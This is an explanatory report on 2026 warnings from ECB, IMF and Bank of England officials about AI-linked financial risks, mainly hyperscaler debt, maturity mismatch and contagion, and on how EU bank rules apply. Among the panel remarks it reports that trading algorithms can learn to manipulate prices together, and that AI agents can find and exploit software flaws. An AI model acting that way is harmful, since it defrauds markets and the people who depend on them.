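# ECB and IMF officials on AI market and debt risks and the limits of EU regulation, July 2026

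## What the officials said, and what was reported

In late June and early July 2026, officials of the European Central Bank (ECB), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Bank of England warned that artificial intelligence could damage the financial system. Several of them spoke at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal. They worried about the borrowing that pays for data centres, trading by software that acts largely on its own, and cyberattacks. Within days, some press reports had reduced these warnings to a claim that EU regulation was failing to keep pace with AI. The officials' published words support the concern about risk, but they give much less support to the claim about EU regulation. The difference matters because a missing law would need a different remedy from banks being too slow to patch their software.

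### Terms and institutions

Financial stability is the ability of banks, markets and payment systems to keep working through a shock. Banks that each look sound can still fail together if they all sell the same assets on the same day or rely on the same cloud provider. Central banks therefore also use macroprudential policy, the rules and powers that protect the financial system as a whole. For example, banks may be required to build up extra capital in good years to absorb losses in bad ones. Most of these tools apply to banks and often don't cover non-banks (investment funds, insurers, private credit funds), which lend or invest without being banks and now hold a good part of the debt and shares that companies issue.

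The newer term is the AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through a chain of actions with little human direction. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, her Sintra speech for the Bank of England, described how the technology developed. Around 2020, generative systems produced content on request. From late 2024, developers trained them to reason through a request, and agents can now carry out a series of actions by themselves. In "agentic" trading or payments, such a system places the order or pays the bill. Banks mostly do not give AI that much autonomy. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reported in October that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks used generative AI. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said at the time that most uses involved limited autonomy, though agents were starting to take on more discretion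 in areas such as trading strategies.

None of the institutions these officials work for can pass EU laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member states' governments, amend and adopt them. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force.

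The ECB sets interest rates for the euro area and directly supervises its largest banks, just over a hundred of them. It can order one of those banks to repair weak controls, and it can raise some of the capital buffers that national authorities have set. It also gives opinions on draft EU laws in its field. It does not supervise investment funds or AI developers.

Lagarde also chairs the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB). Central Banking's *‘Unpredictable’ risk driven by AI, geopolitics* describes the board as overseeing macro-level risks to the financial system across Europe. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads through the financial system and harms the wider economy. The ESRB can issue warnings and recommendations but cannot make binding rules. An authority that receives a recommendation must act on it or explain why it has not.

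The IMF examines its member countries' financial systems and advises their governments, but it does not regulate banks. Its speaker in Sintra, Tobias Adrian, directs its Monetary and Capital Markets Department and, according to the ECB's (2026) speaker profiles, leads its work on financial sector surveillance and macroprudential policy. The Bank of England, by contrast, supervises British banks and insurers, and its Financial Policy Committee can direct UK regulators to use certain macroprudential tools. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's Deputy Governor for Financial Stability, sits on that committee. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), led by chief executive Nikhil Rathi, regulates the conduct of financial firms and markets in the UK. The UK left the EU in 2020, so neither British body writes or enforces EU rules.

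### The sequence of statements

The warnings began before Sintra, with a speech Lagarde gave in Venice in mid-June. Stan (2026), in *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises*, reported that she argued that financial crises, rather than technology, destroy jobs and savings, and that she wanted AI governed along the lines of nuclear non-proliferation treaties. The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, spoke in Brussels at about the same time. According to Yellow's *Lagarde Urges Nuclear-Style AI Treaty After 109-Bank ECB Test*, she warned that someone could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos against the financial system.

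Rathi then gave a speech on 24 June at a conference of techUK, the British technology trade association. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026) said that AI was evolving faster than traditional regulation and that the FCA was rethinking how to be an effective regulator. On the same day, two journalists from the French business daily *Les Échos* interviewed Lagarde, and the newspaper published the interview on 2 July. Later coverage tended to conflate the speech and the interview with the forum.

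The forum ran from 29 June to 1 July. Lagarde opened it with a dinner speech on interest rates, *Back to basics in an uncertain environment* (2026), in which she did not discuss AI. The ECB's programme (2026) lists the main AI session, late the next morning, as a ninety-minute panel on artificial intelligence and financial stability, chaired by Isabel Schnabel of the ECB's Executive Board. According to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2026), the panellists came from the IMF, the Bank of England, the University of Pennsylvania and the investment firm Apollo Global Management.

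In *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, Adrian (2026) said that debt-funded investment whose profits might not last was a greater concern for systemic risk than the high share prices of AI firms. He also described how AI was changing lending, trading and risk management. Breeden said her "most proximate" concern was the ability of AI agents to find and exploit software flaws, and she also discussed agentic trading and agentic payments. The other two panellists, Itay Goldstein, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, were not officials. Goldstein described trading algorithms that learn to manipulate prices together. Slok said AI would affect financial stability whether it "overdelivers" or "underdelivers", as reported in Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026). Schnabel said a cyberattack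 on one large cloud provider could hit several financial institutions at once, according to ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*.

In Sintra, the ECB gave OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, his own session with Philip Lane of the Executive Board. Chatterji was less gloomy than some others there, arguing that a task's exposure to AI does not mean that AI will replace the person doing it. The closing policy panel on 1 July brought together Lagarde, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England, Tiff Macklem of the Bank of Canada and Kevin Warsh of the US Federal Reserve, with Sara Eisen of the US business broadcaster CNBC as moderator. Much of the discussion was about growth and prices. The Next Web's *AI’s hopes and fears take over the world’s big central-bank gathering* (2026) reported that Lagarde admitted Europe was lagging in AI investment and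 in frontier companies, the firms that build the most capable models. In the remarks it reported, she did not blame regulation for this.

The *Interview with Les Échos* (2026) came out the next day. The journalists asked Lagarde which risks people were underrating, and she named AI. She said people had talked about hacking and data theft for about a decade, but faster and deeper AI models had created a much more serious risk because the means of defence and the money for them "have yet to be found". She also asked for an international framework. Earlier, she had called the financial sector robust, with "no known risk of significant financial instability", so her warning was about a future danger.

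CNBC reported the warnings on 3 July, and Cointelegraph, a cryptocurrency news site, did so on 6 July. On 7 July the ESRB and the Bank of England each issued a report on the risks that AI models pose to financial institutions, according to PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026).

| Official | Text | Risks from AI | Remarks on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi, FCA | Speech, 24 June | AI outrunning regulators | Traditional regulation is slower than AI |
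| Lagarde, ECB | Opening speech, 29 June | None | Oversight of non-banks has lagged |
| Adrian, IMF | Panel remarks, 30 June | Debt, lending, trading, fraud and cyberattacks | Asks whether existing market safeguards suit agentic trading |
| Breeden, Bank of England | Panel speech, 30 June | Cyberattacks, trading, payments, with a short passage on debt | Asks whether existing frameworks remain sufficient |
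| Lagarde, ECB | Interview of 24 June, out on 2 July | Cyberattacks | Wants an international framework |

### The claim about EU regulation

The phrase about EU regulations "struggling to keep pace" is Cointelegraph's own summary. Lagarde, Adrian and Breeden do not mention the AI Act in any of the texts in the table, or call any other EU law on technology or finance too slow or too weak.

The sharpest remark about slow rule-making came from Rathi, who runs a UK agency, the FCA. *Ευρωπαίοι τραπεζίτες* ("European bankers"; Νιάκα, 2026), published by the Greek news site Sofokleousin on 5 July, opens with a warning from leading European bankers and regulators that AI is outrunning supervisors' ability to make rules. The first official it cites is Rathi, who said the classic cycle of making regulations simply does not work when technology moves on within weeks or a few months. He was on neither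 the AI panel nor the policy panel in Sintra, and he had already made the argument to a British audience on 24 June. *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes him as saying then that "Legislation will never keep up." Calling him European is fair geographically, but his remark is weak evidence about EU law because he was explaining how a UK agency meant to change.

Νιάκα also reported Lagarde's warning about cyber risk alongside the discussions in Sintra, matching her *Les Échos* interview almost point for point. Lagarde may have repeated the warning in Portugal, but the interview took place five days before the forum opened. In it, she described defence against attacks and the funding for it, not legislation, as lagging behind AI.

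The passage closest to the headline in Lagarde's own speeches at the time is from the opening dinner, when she said that financial stability challenges might be building among non-banks, "where oversight has not kept pace". The wording closely resembles Cointelegraph's, but the sentence is about funds and other non-bank lenders, not AI. If anything, her Venice speech supports the opposite view. Yellow quoted her as saying that "we cannot stop artificial intelligence, even with our sound regulations". She could call the regulations sound and still think they are not enough, and it is hard to conclude more from one quoted sentence.

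Breeden came closest to the general point when she said that authorities must keep asking whether "technology-agnostic regulatory frameworks remain sufficient", meaning rules that apply to an activity whatever tool a firm uses for it. She added that the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was unrealistic to expect a human to approve everything an agent does. She was speaking as a senior official of a UK institution, her doubts were about trading and payments, and she left the question open. Adrian also asked whether the tools that halt disorderly trading on exchanges would work in less organised markets, and noted that regulators had already begun to issue guidance on AI in lending.

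The prepared texts do not include everything said in Sintra. ChannelNews quoted Adrian as most worried that "there's leverage by the borrowers and there's leverage by the investors" (leverage is the use of borrowed money to fund investment), but the part about investors is not in his prepared remarks for the panel. Someone may therefore have criticised EU law aloud, but Reuters, The Next Web and ChannelNews all covered the forum, and none of them attributes such a criticism to anyone. In their own paraphrases, Reuters wrote that many speakers feared finance officials had "few if any tools" to stop AI from disrupting things, and ChannelNews wrote of risks that might move faster than regulators can respond. Such paraphrases could easily have led to a headline about "EU regulations", particularly since the ECB hosted the forum, but that inference is the press's.

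The broader complaint about speed is easier to believe. Breeden cited measurements of the length of software task that the latest AI models could complete. That length was doubling roughly every seven months in 2019 and about every four months by 2024. She thought the advances of spring 2026 in finding cyber vulnerabilities might mean an even faster pace. At four months per doubling, the more than three years that the AI Act took would cover nine doublings, about a 500-fold increase. This is only a rough comparison, since a law written in general terms does not go out of date each time a model improves. Whether EU rules leave gaps depends on what they require and of whom, and the statements of June and July 2026 contain almost nothing on that.

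### Which debt the officials meant

The "debt risks" in the coverage are about borrowing by companies, not governments. The largest technology firms have begun to borrow heavily to build data centres and buy chips for them, and Adrian was concerned about whether profits from AI would hold up long enough to support that debt. Breeden's short passage on finance was also about company debt. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had concluded in April that large technology companies were still funding most AI infrastructure from cash flows and equity, but that debt financing was rising rapidly, "in some new and complex ways".

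When *Les Échos* asked Lagarde whether the level of public debt worried her, she said she was not concerned about the euro area as a whole, "provided that commitments are honoured". She put the euro area's debt at around 88% of GDP, acknowledged that this was outside the prescribed limits, and said that the paths of some member states needed close watching and in some cases correction. She placed Greece, Italy, Belgium and France at one end of the range, and Luxembourg, Estonia and Ireland at the other. AI came up two questions later, and she did not link it to public debt.

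## How AI share prices and AI borrowing could harm the financial system

Share prices depend on what investors expect companies to earn, so the belief that AI will be very profitable raises AI companies' share prices long before the profits arrive. The companies then spend heavily on data centres and chips, and in 2026 they have borrowed a growing part of the money. If the profits disappoint, share prices fall and lenders ask for higher interest. Companies that counted on raising new money then have to cut spending, which lowers their suppliers' income. The losses reach banks, investment funds, insurers and households in the euro area as well as in the United States, because they own the shares and the debt.

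The harm from a fall in AI share prices depends mostly on how much companies and investors have borrowed. If they have borrowed little, shareholders lose money, but companies and funds can still pay their debts.

### Share prices and the profits they assume

In Sintra, Adrian compared US share valuations with past levels. Earlier in 2026, the valuation of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, was around the 95th percentile, meaning it had been lower about 95% of the time, and on some days it was higher still. By late June it had fallen to nearer the 80th percentile, partly because prices had adjusted and partly because companies kept earning more than investors expected.

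Adrian took this as one reason why the boom did not look, "at least so far", like a classic bubble. He argued that in a bubble, market discipline weakens and prices rise across a whole sector. In 2026 investors were still distinguishing between companies, paying very high prices for some chipmakers and selling heavily in parts of the software sector because AI might ruin those companies' business. This is decent evidence that investors were not buying indiscriminately, but weaker evidence that the prices are right. An investor who sells shares in a software company because they expect AI to replace its product is making much the same bet on AI as one who buys shares in a chipmaker.

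US shares look more expensive on other measures. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July, the extra return they offered over bonds, based on ten years of past earnings, was approaching the low levels last seen in the dotcom bubble of the late 1990s. Past earnings make companies with fast-growing profits look expensive, which may explain part of the gap with Adrian's 80th percentile. But the extra return was also historically low when the Bank used forecasts of earnings three years ahead. Even without the top 30 AI-related stocks, the index was about as expensive on the measure based on past earnings as at any time since 2007.

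The market has also become more concentrated. AI companies made up around half of the S&P 500's value in June 2026, up from around a quarter in 2022. The index accounts for around half the value of the world's listed shares, so its AI companies make up roughly a quarter of the world's stock market.

Investors have high expectations for these companies. In a letter of 6 November to two members of the European Parliament, Lagarde (2026) noted that analysts expected earnings per share in the S&P 500's technology sector to grow by around 45% a year over the next three to five years. At that rate, earnings per share would triple in three years and rise more than sixfold in five.

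For this to happen, companies have to get enough chips, electricity and water to build the data centres, and other businesses have to find AI reliable and cheap enough to use widely. The Bank of England noted that agents may make the second condition harder to meet, because long chains of reasoning use more computing and cost more. Adrian had doubts about competition, because open-source models limit what a developer can charge for its own, and rivalry among the developers of the most capable models may erode profits for some of them. A cheap, good model would help the businesses that use AI but hurt the companies that borrowed to build expensive ones. AI could raise productivity as much as its supporters hope and still leave many of its investors with losses.

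### From cash to borrowed money

The five US companies that matter most here are Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They are known as hyperscalers because they run cloud data centres on a very large scale. For years they could pay for their investment with the cash their businesses generated, but according to the Bank of England, the investment that AI companies needed outgrew that cash in 2025. In December 2025 analysts expected the five to spend less than $600 billion on capital investment in 2028. By July 2026 that forecast had risen to over $1 trillion.

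Adrian said in June that the largest technology firms were financing about half of their AI investment in credit markets. The trend had gone further by 18 November, when the ECB published its *Financial Stability Review* (2026). In *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* ("ECB warns of new credit risk"), an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, Colliander (2026) reported that most hyperscalers' free cash flow, the operating cash left after investment, had turned negative during the year.

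Some of the outside money comes from selling new shares, which is safer for the financial system than borrowing because a company doesn't have to repay shareholders. Alphabet raised just under $85 billion this way in the second quarter of 2026. But Morgan Stanley estimated that debt could cover more than half of the outside money that data centres need between 2026 and 2028.

Outstanding AI debt was modest at the start of 2026, and the Bank of England thought this had limited the immediate risk. New borrowing is quickly adding to that debt, as the gap between the two columns below indicates.

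| Market | Share of existing debt | Share of new debt in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US bonds with high credit ratings | Five hyperscalers: 3% at end-2025 | Over 15% up to early May |
| US bonds with low credit ratings | AI companies: 1% at end-2025 | 41% in the first half, leaving out refinancing |
| Euro bonds of companies | Hyperscalers: slightly over 1% in August | Just under 10% of non-financial companies' bonds |

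According to Colliander, by November the hyperscalers had sold over $200 billion of bonds on the US market that year and were competing with financial companies to be its largest borrowers. Barclays analysts had expected $240 billion of highly rated bonds for the whole year. For comparison, the six biggest US banks typically issue $150–170 billion of senior debt a year.

Private credit, meaning loans made directly by funds and other non-banks, is harder to follow because the loans do not trade on public markets. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, estimated that the share of private credit going to AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. In its previous review, in May, the ECB warned that greater exposure to North American private credit could endanger the European financial system, the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026) reported.

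A company's balance sheet can also leave out much of what the company has promised to pay. For example, a hyperscaler may sign a long lease on a data centre that a separate company builds with borrowed money. The separate company owes the debt, but its lenders rely on the hyperscaler's rent. Colliander reported an ECB estimate that the big technology firms had over $4 trillion in commitments of this general kind at the end of June 2026, considerably more than the debts on their balance sheets.

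Lagarde described such commitments as agreements to lease or buy AI infrastructure in the future. The companies will get data centres and chips in return, so this does not mean they have secretly borrowed $4 trillion. She also called the commitments "debt-like", with good reason, because a company that has signed them has to keep paying when its revenue falls. The risk to lenders depends on details that outsiders often can't see, especially the quality of the leases and guarantees behind each loan. *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), a separate box in the November review, covers AI borrowing.

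### Debt that lasts longer than the chips

Adrian was also concerned about a maturity mismatch. Chips and data centres may lose their value quickly, while the debt that pays for them can run for many years. In a hypothetical example, a firm spends 100 on a data centre, with 60 going on chips that last five years and 40 on buildings that last twenty. It borrows 50 of the 100 for ten years and repays nothing until the end. If the firm spreads each asset's cost evenly over its life (straight-line depreciation), the chips lose 12 a year and the buildings lose 2. After five years, the assets are worth 30 on its books, but it still owes 50.

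| After | Chips | Buildings | All assets | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 60 | 40 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 years | 24 | 34 | 58 | 50 |
| 4 years | 12 | 32 | 44 | 50 |
| 5 years | 0 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| 10 years | 0 | 20 | 20 | 50 |

The data centre is worth 58 after three years and 44 after four, so during the fourth year its value falls below the 50 the firm owes. This does not make the firm bankrupt, because the lenders can't demand repayment until year ten. But in year five the chips have worn out, and the firm needs another 60 to replace them while it still owes the full 50. It then has to go back to investors and accept whatever terms they offer.

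All of this is harmless if earnings are strong. If the data centre brings in 20 a year after running costs, interest and tax, the firm can set aside 12 a year for new chips and 5 for the loan, leaving 3 for its owners. The assets in the table still fall below the debt, but the firm's savings cover the difference. If the data centre brings in only 3 a year, then after five years the firm has 15 in cash and buildings worth 30. That is 45 in total against a debt of 50, and the firm would probably struggle to borrow another 60 for new chips.

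The result depends quite a lot on how long the chips last. The debt exceeds the assets after a little over five years if the chips last eight years, and after little more than two if they last three. The Bank of England found mixed evidence on the chips' lifespan. Shortages have kept older chips in demand, which supports the longer figure, but rapid innovation could make them obsolete sooner.

The example probably overstates the mismatch in the debt issued up to the middle of 2026. According to the Bank of England, most of that debt had paid for buildings and facilities, while other money paid for the chips. Buildings last longer than chips, though a data centre that can't support the newest chips may lose its value early. Chips are set to add more to the mismatch. JP Morgan estimated that they may need over $2 trillion of funding over five years, and most debt investors prefer to lend for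 longer than a chip lasts. The ECB sounded more worried in November. According to Colliander's account of its review, the debts already run longer than the economic life of many of the assets they finance, particularly advanced chips.

### Circular financing

Some of the demand for AI products comes from companies that the sellers have funded. In the simplest case, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker's reported sales rise by the same amount, although no outside customer has paid anything yet. Its share price may then rise, which would allow it to invest more.

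Such a deal can be sound, because the developer gets chips and may sell what it makes with them at a profit. But the chipmaker's sales are a poor measure of demand for AI in the rest of the economy, and if the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a customer. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, wrote in the foreword to the November review that circular financing made "intrinsic demand hard to gauge". Lagarde's letter described a wider network of AI companies that own parts of one another and have promised to buy from one another.

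Companies across the industry depend on one another in the same way, though less heavily. Chipmakers, data-centre builders and hardware suppliers earn income from the hyperscalers' spending, and AI developers earn theirs using the computing capacity that the hyperscalers build. The Bank of England concluded that one piece of bad news could lead investors to lower their earnings forecasts for many of these companies at once. An investor who owns shares in ten AI companies may therefore have spread the risk much less than it seems.

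### How losses would spread

Lenders have already become a little more demanding. Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues (2026) found in *Big tech, big debt*, an August post on the ECB's blog, that the hyperscalers' credit spreads in euro (the extra interest they pay over a benchmark rate) rose on news of higher AI spending and further bond sales, while other companies' spreads stayed stable. By November the hyperscalers' spreads had widened compared with those of other companies with the same credit rating, especially on longer bonds. Colliander reported that the ECB saw this as a possible sign that investors considered the ratings too generous. Hyperscalers can afford slightly more expensive debt, but a firm like the one in the example, which has to buy new chips before it has repaid the old loan, could fail if it had to borrow on worse terms.

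A fall in share prices does more damage when investors have borrowed to buy the shares. When a hedge fund's holdings lose value, its banks ask for more collateral, and the fund often has to sell assets to raise the money. Its sales push prices down further, and it may also sell government bonds or other assets unrelated to AI. By July 2026, hedge funds' borrowing from banks against shares had risen by around 40% in a year to a record, and the funds had concentrated more of their bets in sectors such as semiconductors. Automated trading could speed up the selling.

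Small investors also borrow through exchange-traded funds (ETFs) that multiply the daily gains and losses of the shares they track. These funds have to buy when prices rise and sell when prices fall. They are still small, with around $200 billion of shares in the United States, compared with some $15 trillion in ordinary share ETFs.

According to Colliander, the hedge fund Situational Awareness came close to collapse in July when its leveraged AI bets went wrong, and its assets shrank from around $45 billion to $10 billion. The ECB still judged euro area banks to be in good shape four months later, so the system could absorb the near-failure of one fund of that size. This is weaker evidence of what would happen if several funds with similar bets had to sell in the same week.

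Funds that have not borrowed can also be forced to sell assets. In *The AI boom*, another ECB blog post, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) explained that when savers withdraw their money, a fund first sells whatever it can sell easily. If the withdrawals continue, it has to sell other assets at distressed prices, which lowers the value of every similar fund and gives more savers a reason to withdraw.

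The Bank of England estimated the damage from a scenario in which investors lose faith in AI's productivity and profits. US shares fall by 45% over six quarters, credit spreads for companies rise by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens for a long time. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. Share prices account for about 36% of the fall in output and credit spreads for about 50%, which fits Adrian's view that debt deserves more attention than share prices.

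UK banks had withstood the Bank's earlier stress tests, which covered economic damage on this scale. The Bank also thought that a fall in share prices alone was unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly. However, the scenario assumed that US and UK government bond markets kept working well, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious if those markets had come under pressure.

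That assumption may be the weakest part of the exercise. Investors currently expect AI to speed up economic growth, which would make public debt easier to carry. If they changed their minds, they could cut their valuations of AI companies and of heavily indebted governments' bonds at the same time. An AI crash could therefore affect public debt as well as company debt, which was the subject of the officials' warnings in Sintra. Andersson and colleagues added that governments and central banks have less room to soften a crash with public money or lower interest rates than they had after the dotcom bubble.

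### What the euro area owns

In her letter, Lagarde named falling share prices and market contagion as the main ways trouble would reach the euro area, because its exposure to AI-related debt "remains low for now". The available figures support her. Andersson and colleagues estimate that euro area households held around €440 billion in US technology shares in the third quarter of 2025. Households own most of these shares through funds, often cheap ones that track a world index, and may not know how much of their money is in a few companies. Insurers and pension funds have large holdings too. According to Colliander, US technology and AI companies made up between 16% and 26% of the shares that euro area non-banks held in November.

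By comparison, the hyperscalers had only around €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding in August. A 10% fall in US technology shares would cost euro area households about €44 billion, more than investors would lose if all those bonds became worthless. A 45% fall, as in the Bank of England's scenario, would cost them nearly €200 billion, and a weaker dollar would add to the loss. The comparison understates euro area investors' exposure to AI debt because it leaves out their dollar bonds and private loans.

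Hyperscalers' borrowing through euro bonds is growing fast. Amazon raised €14.5 billion in March in the largest sale ever on the euro corporate bond market, Bahceli reported for Reuters on 1 June. Duquerroy and colleagues found that hyperscalers accounted for 15% of the increase in euro area investors' holdings of euro corporate bonds in the year to March 2026. Pension funds and insurers were keen buyers because they have pensions and claims to pay decades from now and want safe, long-term bonds.

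As a result, the exposure is uneven. Hyperscalers make up just over 1% of the euro corporate bond indices, but Colliander put them at nearly 8% of highly rated euro bonds with more than ten years left to run. An insurer that buys mainly long bonds can therefore own several times as much AI debt as the market average suggests. *Big tech's growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market* (Vaz Cruz, 2026), another box in the November review, examined what this means for investors.

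Large borrowers can also make borrowing more expensive for others. Investors may sell other companies' bonds to buy the hyperscalers', and index funds must buy more of the hyperscalers' bonds as their weight in the index grows. So far there is little sign of this in Europe. Demand for euro area companies' new bonds stayed strong through August, although some companies reportedly avoided issuing bonds on the same days as the hyperscalers. In November, Lagarde still saw only small, temporary effects on similar corporate bonds and no significant effect on government bond yields.

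Banks have little direct exposure to AI-related assets, and the ECB did not expect a fall in the value of those assets to directly hurt banks in a material way. Banks' problem loans were also at a record low of 2.2% in September. But banks increasingly depend on non-banks for funding, so heavy withdrawals from investment funds could hurt even banks that own hardly any AI shares or debt.

### Real earnings and the dotcom comparison

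After the dotcom boom ended in March 2000, the crash destroyed more than $5 trillion of stock market value and US unemployment rose from 4% to 6%, according to *Why the AI boom Is unlike the dot-com boom*. The article's main argument for a different outcome this time is that companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta, which are in no danger of going under, finance and control much of AI. Most hyperscalers have credit ratings of AA- or above, close to the top of the scale. Adrian also pointed to profits, which had been even stronger than investors' high hopes.

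The Irish Times' *The AI boom is not a bubble* (2026) defines a bubble as prices that exceed any rational estimate of future returns, and argues that such irrationality is hard to find in the AI boom. It adds that the boom may still turn into a bust, and that plenty of the money invested may earn poor returns.

The ECB was more worried in November, although it did not call AI a bubble. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) links the parallel to AI's "rapid shift" into debt finance. The ECB also saw a warning in the number of companies going public. Colliander reported the ECB's estimate that these offerings would raise around $212 billion in the United States in 2026, compared with about $44 billion in 2025. SpaceX, which is partly an AI company, led these offerings in June, and Anthropic was due to start trading on 19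 November. The total was on course to pass the dotcom peak as a share of US GDP, and waves like this have often come near the top of the market.

Andersson and colleagues thought the argument over whether investors are rational mattered less than it seems, because a correction is likely either way. If investors are overconfident, prices fall when the confidence fades. Prices can also fall if investors are rational. At first a new technology is a small experiment, and investors can offset the risk of failure by owning other things. Shares in the companies developing it are worth a lot, even if most of those companies will fail, because a few might become enormously valuable. Once the whole economy relies on the technology, its failure would hurt everything investors own. They then want a higher return for bearing that risk, so they pay less for the shares, and prices can drop even though the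 technology works and profits are growing.

The authors caution that nobody can know the timing of a correction in advance, and that prices could first rise so far that they would still be above today's level afterward. Their argument supports preparing for a fall but does not help predict one.

When a hyperscaler buys chips, the chipmaker counts the whole sale as revenue at once, but the hyperscaler spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them. In the invented example, the firm pays 60 for chips at the start and records a cost of only 12 a year. When hyperscalers invest quickly, both they and the chipmakers can therefore report excellent profits even while the hyperscalers spend more cash than they take in, which is roughly what happened in 2026. The profits are real, but the chipmakers' profits would shrink as soon as their customers slowed their spending.

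Lenders to the largest companies are much better protected than some others. If AI disappoints, Alphabet and Microsoft can repay their bonds with money from their other large businesses. A fund that has lent to a single new data centre depends on the tenant to keep paying rent and, if the tenant leaves, on the resale value of the building and its chips.

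## EU rules for the banks and funds that finance AI

EU financial law does not limit how much an AI company can borrow. Oracle could double its debt without asking any European financial supervisor. To sell the new bonds to the European public, it would have to publish a prospectus describing the risks, but this would not cap the amount. The law restricts the lenders and investors that European authorities supervise. A euro area bank faces a limit on how much it can lend to one company, and an insurer must hold capital against the bonds it buys, but neither rule applies to a US pension fund that buys the same bonds.

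EU rules can therefore make European lenders safer, but they have little influence on the amount of AI debt, because many of the borrowers and their creditors are American. European money has also been moving to where these rules have the least effect. The ECB blog post *How Cross-Border Flows via Non-bank Financial Institutions Constrain Financing* describes how euro area non-banks shifted toward foreign assets, particularly US shares, while banks lent more to non-banks outside the euro area.

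### Limits on lending to one client

The most direct limit is in the Capital Requirements Regulation, the EU's main rulebook for banks, which caps a bank's exposure to one client at 25% of the bank's Tier 1 capital. This capital is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses first. The bank can subtract some collateral and guarantees before it applies the limit, and it must report any exposure of 10% of Tier 1 capital or more. A bank with €40 billion of Tier 1 capital could therefore have up to €10 billion at risk with one hyperscaler, and would have to report the exposure to its supervisor once it reached €4 billion.

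The limit on lending to a single company protects a bank well against that company's failure, but much less against trouble across an industry. The limit applies to each of the five hyperscalers separately, so a bank could legally lend them a combined 125% of its Tier 1 capital. Euro area banks lend them far less than that, though not because of the rule.

The regulation treats two companies as a single client if one controls the other, or if financial trouble at one would probably leave the other struggling to repay its debts. A company that owns a data centre and gets nearly all its rent from one hyperscaler could meet the second condition. A bank lending to both would then have to add the two loans together, which it can do only if it knows about the lease. The second condition is harder to apply to a chipmaker with several large customers, even if all of them would cut their orders in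 the same month.

The limit also covers only what clients owe the bank. Euro area banks as a group owe non-banks more than non-banks owe them, according to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review, May 2026* (2026), and much of this funding is short-term. About 10% of the non-banks that lend to banks in the repo market (short-term loans against securities) provide more than 80% of the money. A separate rule partly addresses the risk that lenders withdraw their money by requiring banks to hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

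### Capital, buffers and stress tests

Banks must also hold capital against each loan, with more for riskier borrowers. The basic minimum is 8% of risk-weighted assets. Under the standard method, a loan to a company rated AA- or higher counts at 20% of its value, and a loan to an unrated company normally counts at 100%. Lending €100 million to a hyperscaler rated AA- or higher therefore requires €1.6 million of capital, while lending the same amount to an unrated data-centre company normally requires €8 million. Many large banks calculate the weights with their own models and get different figures.

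Neither calculation adds capital for the risk that a bank's AI loans all default together. The standard method also relies on credit ratings, so if the hyperscalers' ratings are too high, as some investors may have begun to suspect by November, banks hold too little capital against loans to those companies.

National authorities can add capital buffers on top of the minimum. They can apply one of these, the systemic risk buffer, to a group of domestic loans, such as loans to companies in one sector. Ireland, for example, could in principle require more capital against loans to Irish data-centre companies. Authorities cannot single out sectors in the same way for loans outside the EU, so a buffer meant for US data centres would probably have to cover loans to US carmakers and supermarkets too. Such a buffer would also do little to discourage lending. A 2% buffer on the €100 million loan to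 an unrated company adds €2 million of capital, which helps the bank absorb a loss but hardly changes whether the loan is worth making.

Buffers are more useful for keeping banks lending after a crash, because authorities can release them when losses arrive. The ECB advised countries in May to keep their releasable buffers in place. On 2 December its vice-president, Vujčić, went further and asked for the principle of building buffers early to be written into EU law, the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported in *Bce*. He said this would make the framework more consistent across countries.

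If the ECB finds that one of the large banks it supervises directly has lent too much to AI companies for its capital or controls, it can require that bank to hold more capital or order it to reduce the exposure. It doesn't need a law that mentions AI to do this.

In a stress test, supervisors describe a bad scenario and calculate what each bank would lose. They may then expect a bank with a poor result to hold more capital, but the test does not forbid any loan. In May the ECB tested a shock to private credit and related markets. It found that banks would lose no more than 1.3% of their total equity, according to Insurance Journal's *Private Credit Losses May Hit Insurers More Than Banks, ECB Says* (2026), because their loans to private credit funds were fairly small and had to be repaid before the funds' investors.

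The exposures behind this result are modest. FStech's *Eurozone not systemically vulnerable to private credit risks, ECB says* put banks' exposure to private credit worldwide at €62.5 billion, or 0.2% of their assets. Private credit made up 2.3% of insurers' assets and 1.4% of pension funds', although a small number of large institutions held much of the total. Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Stress in global private credit markets*, the ECB study behind these figures, that private credit was unlikely to cause a systemic crisis by itself. They were more concerned about insurers and pension funds, which could lose more if the trouble spread to leveraged loans, high-yield bonds and shares. They also warned that their estimates of direct exposures could be too low because the markets are opaque.

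### What the fund rules cover

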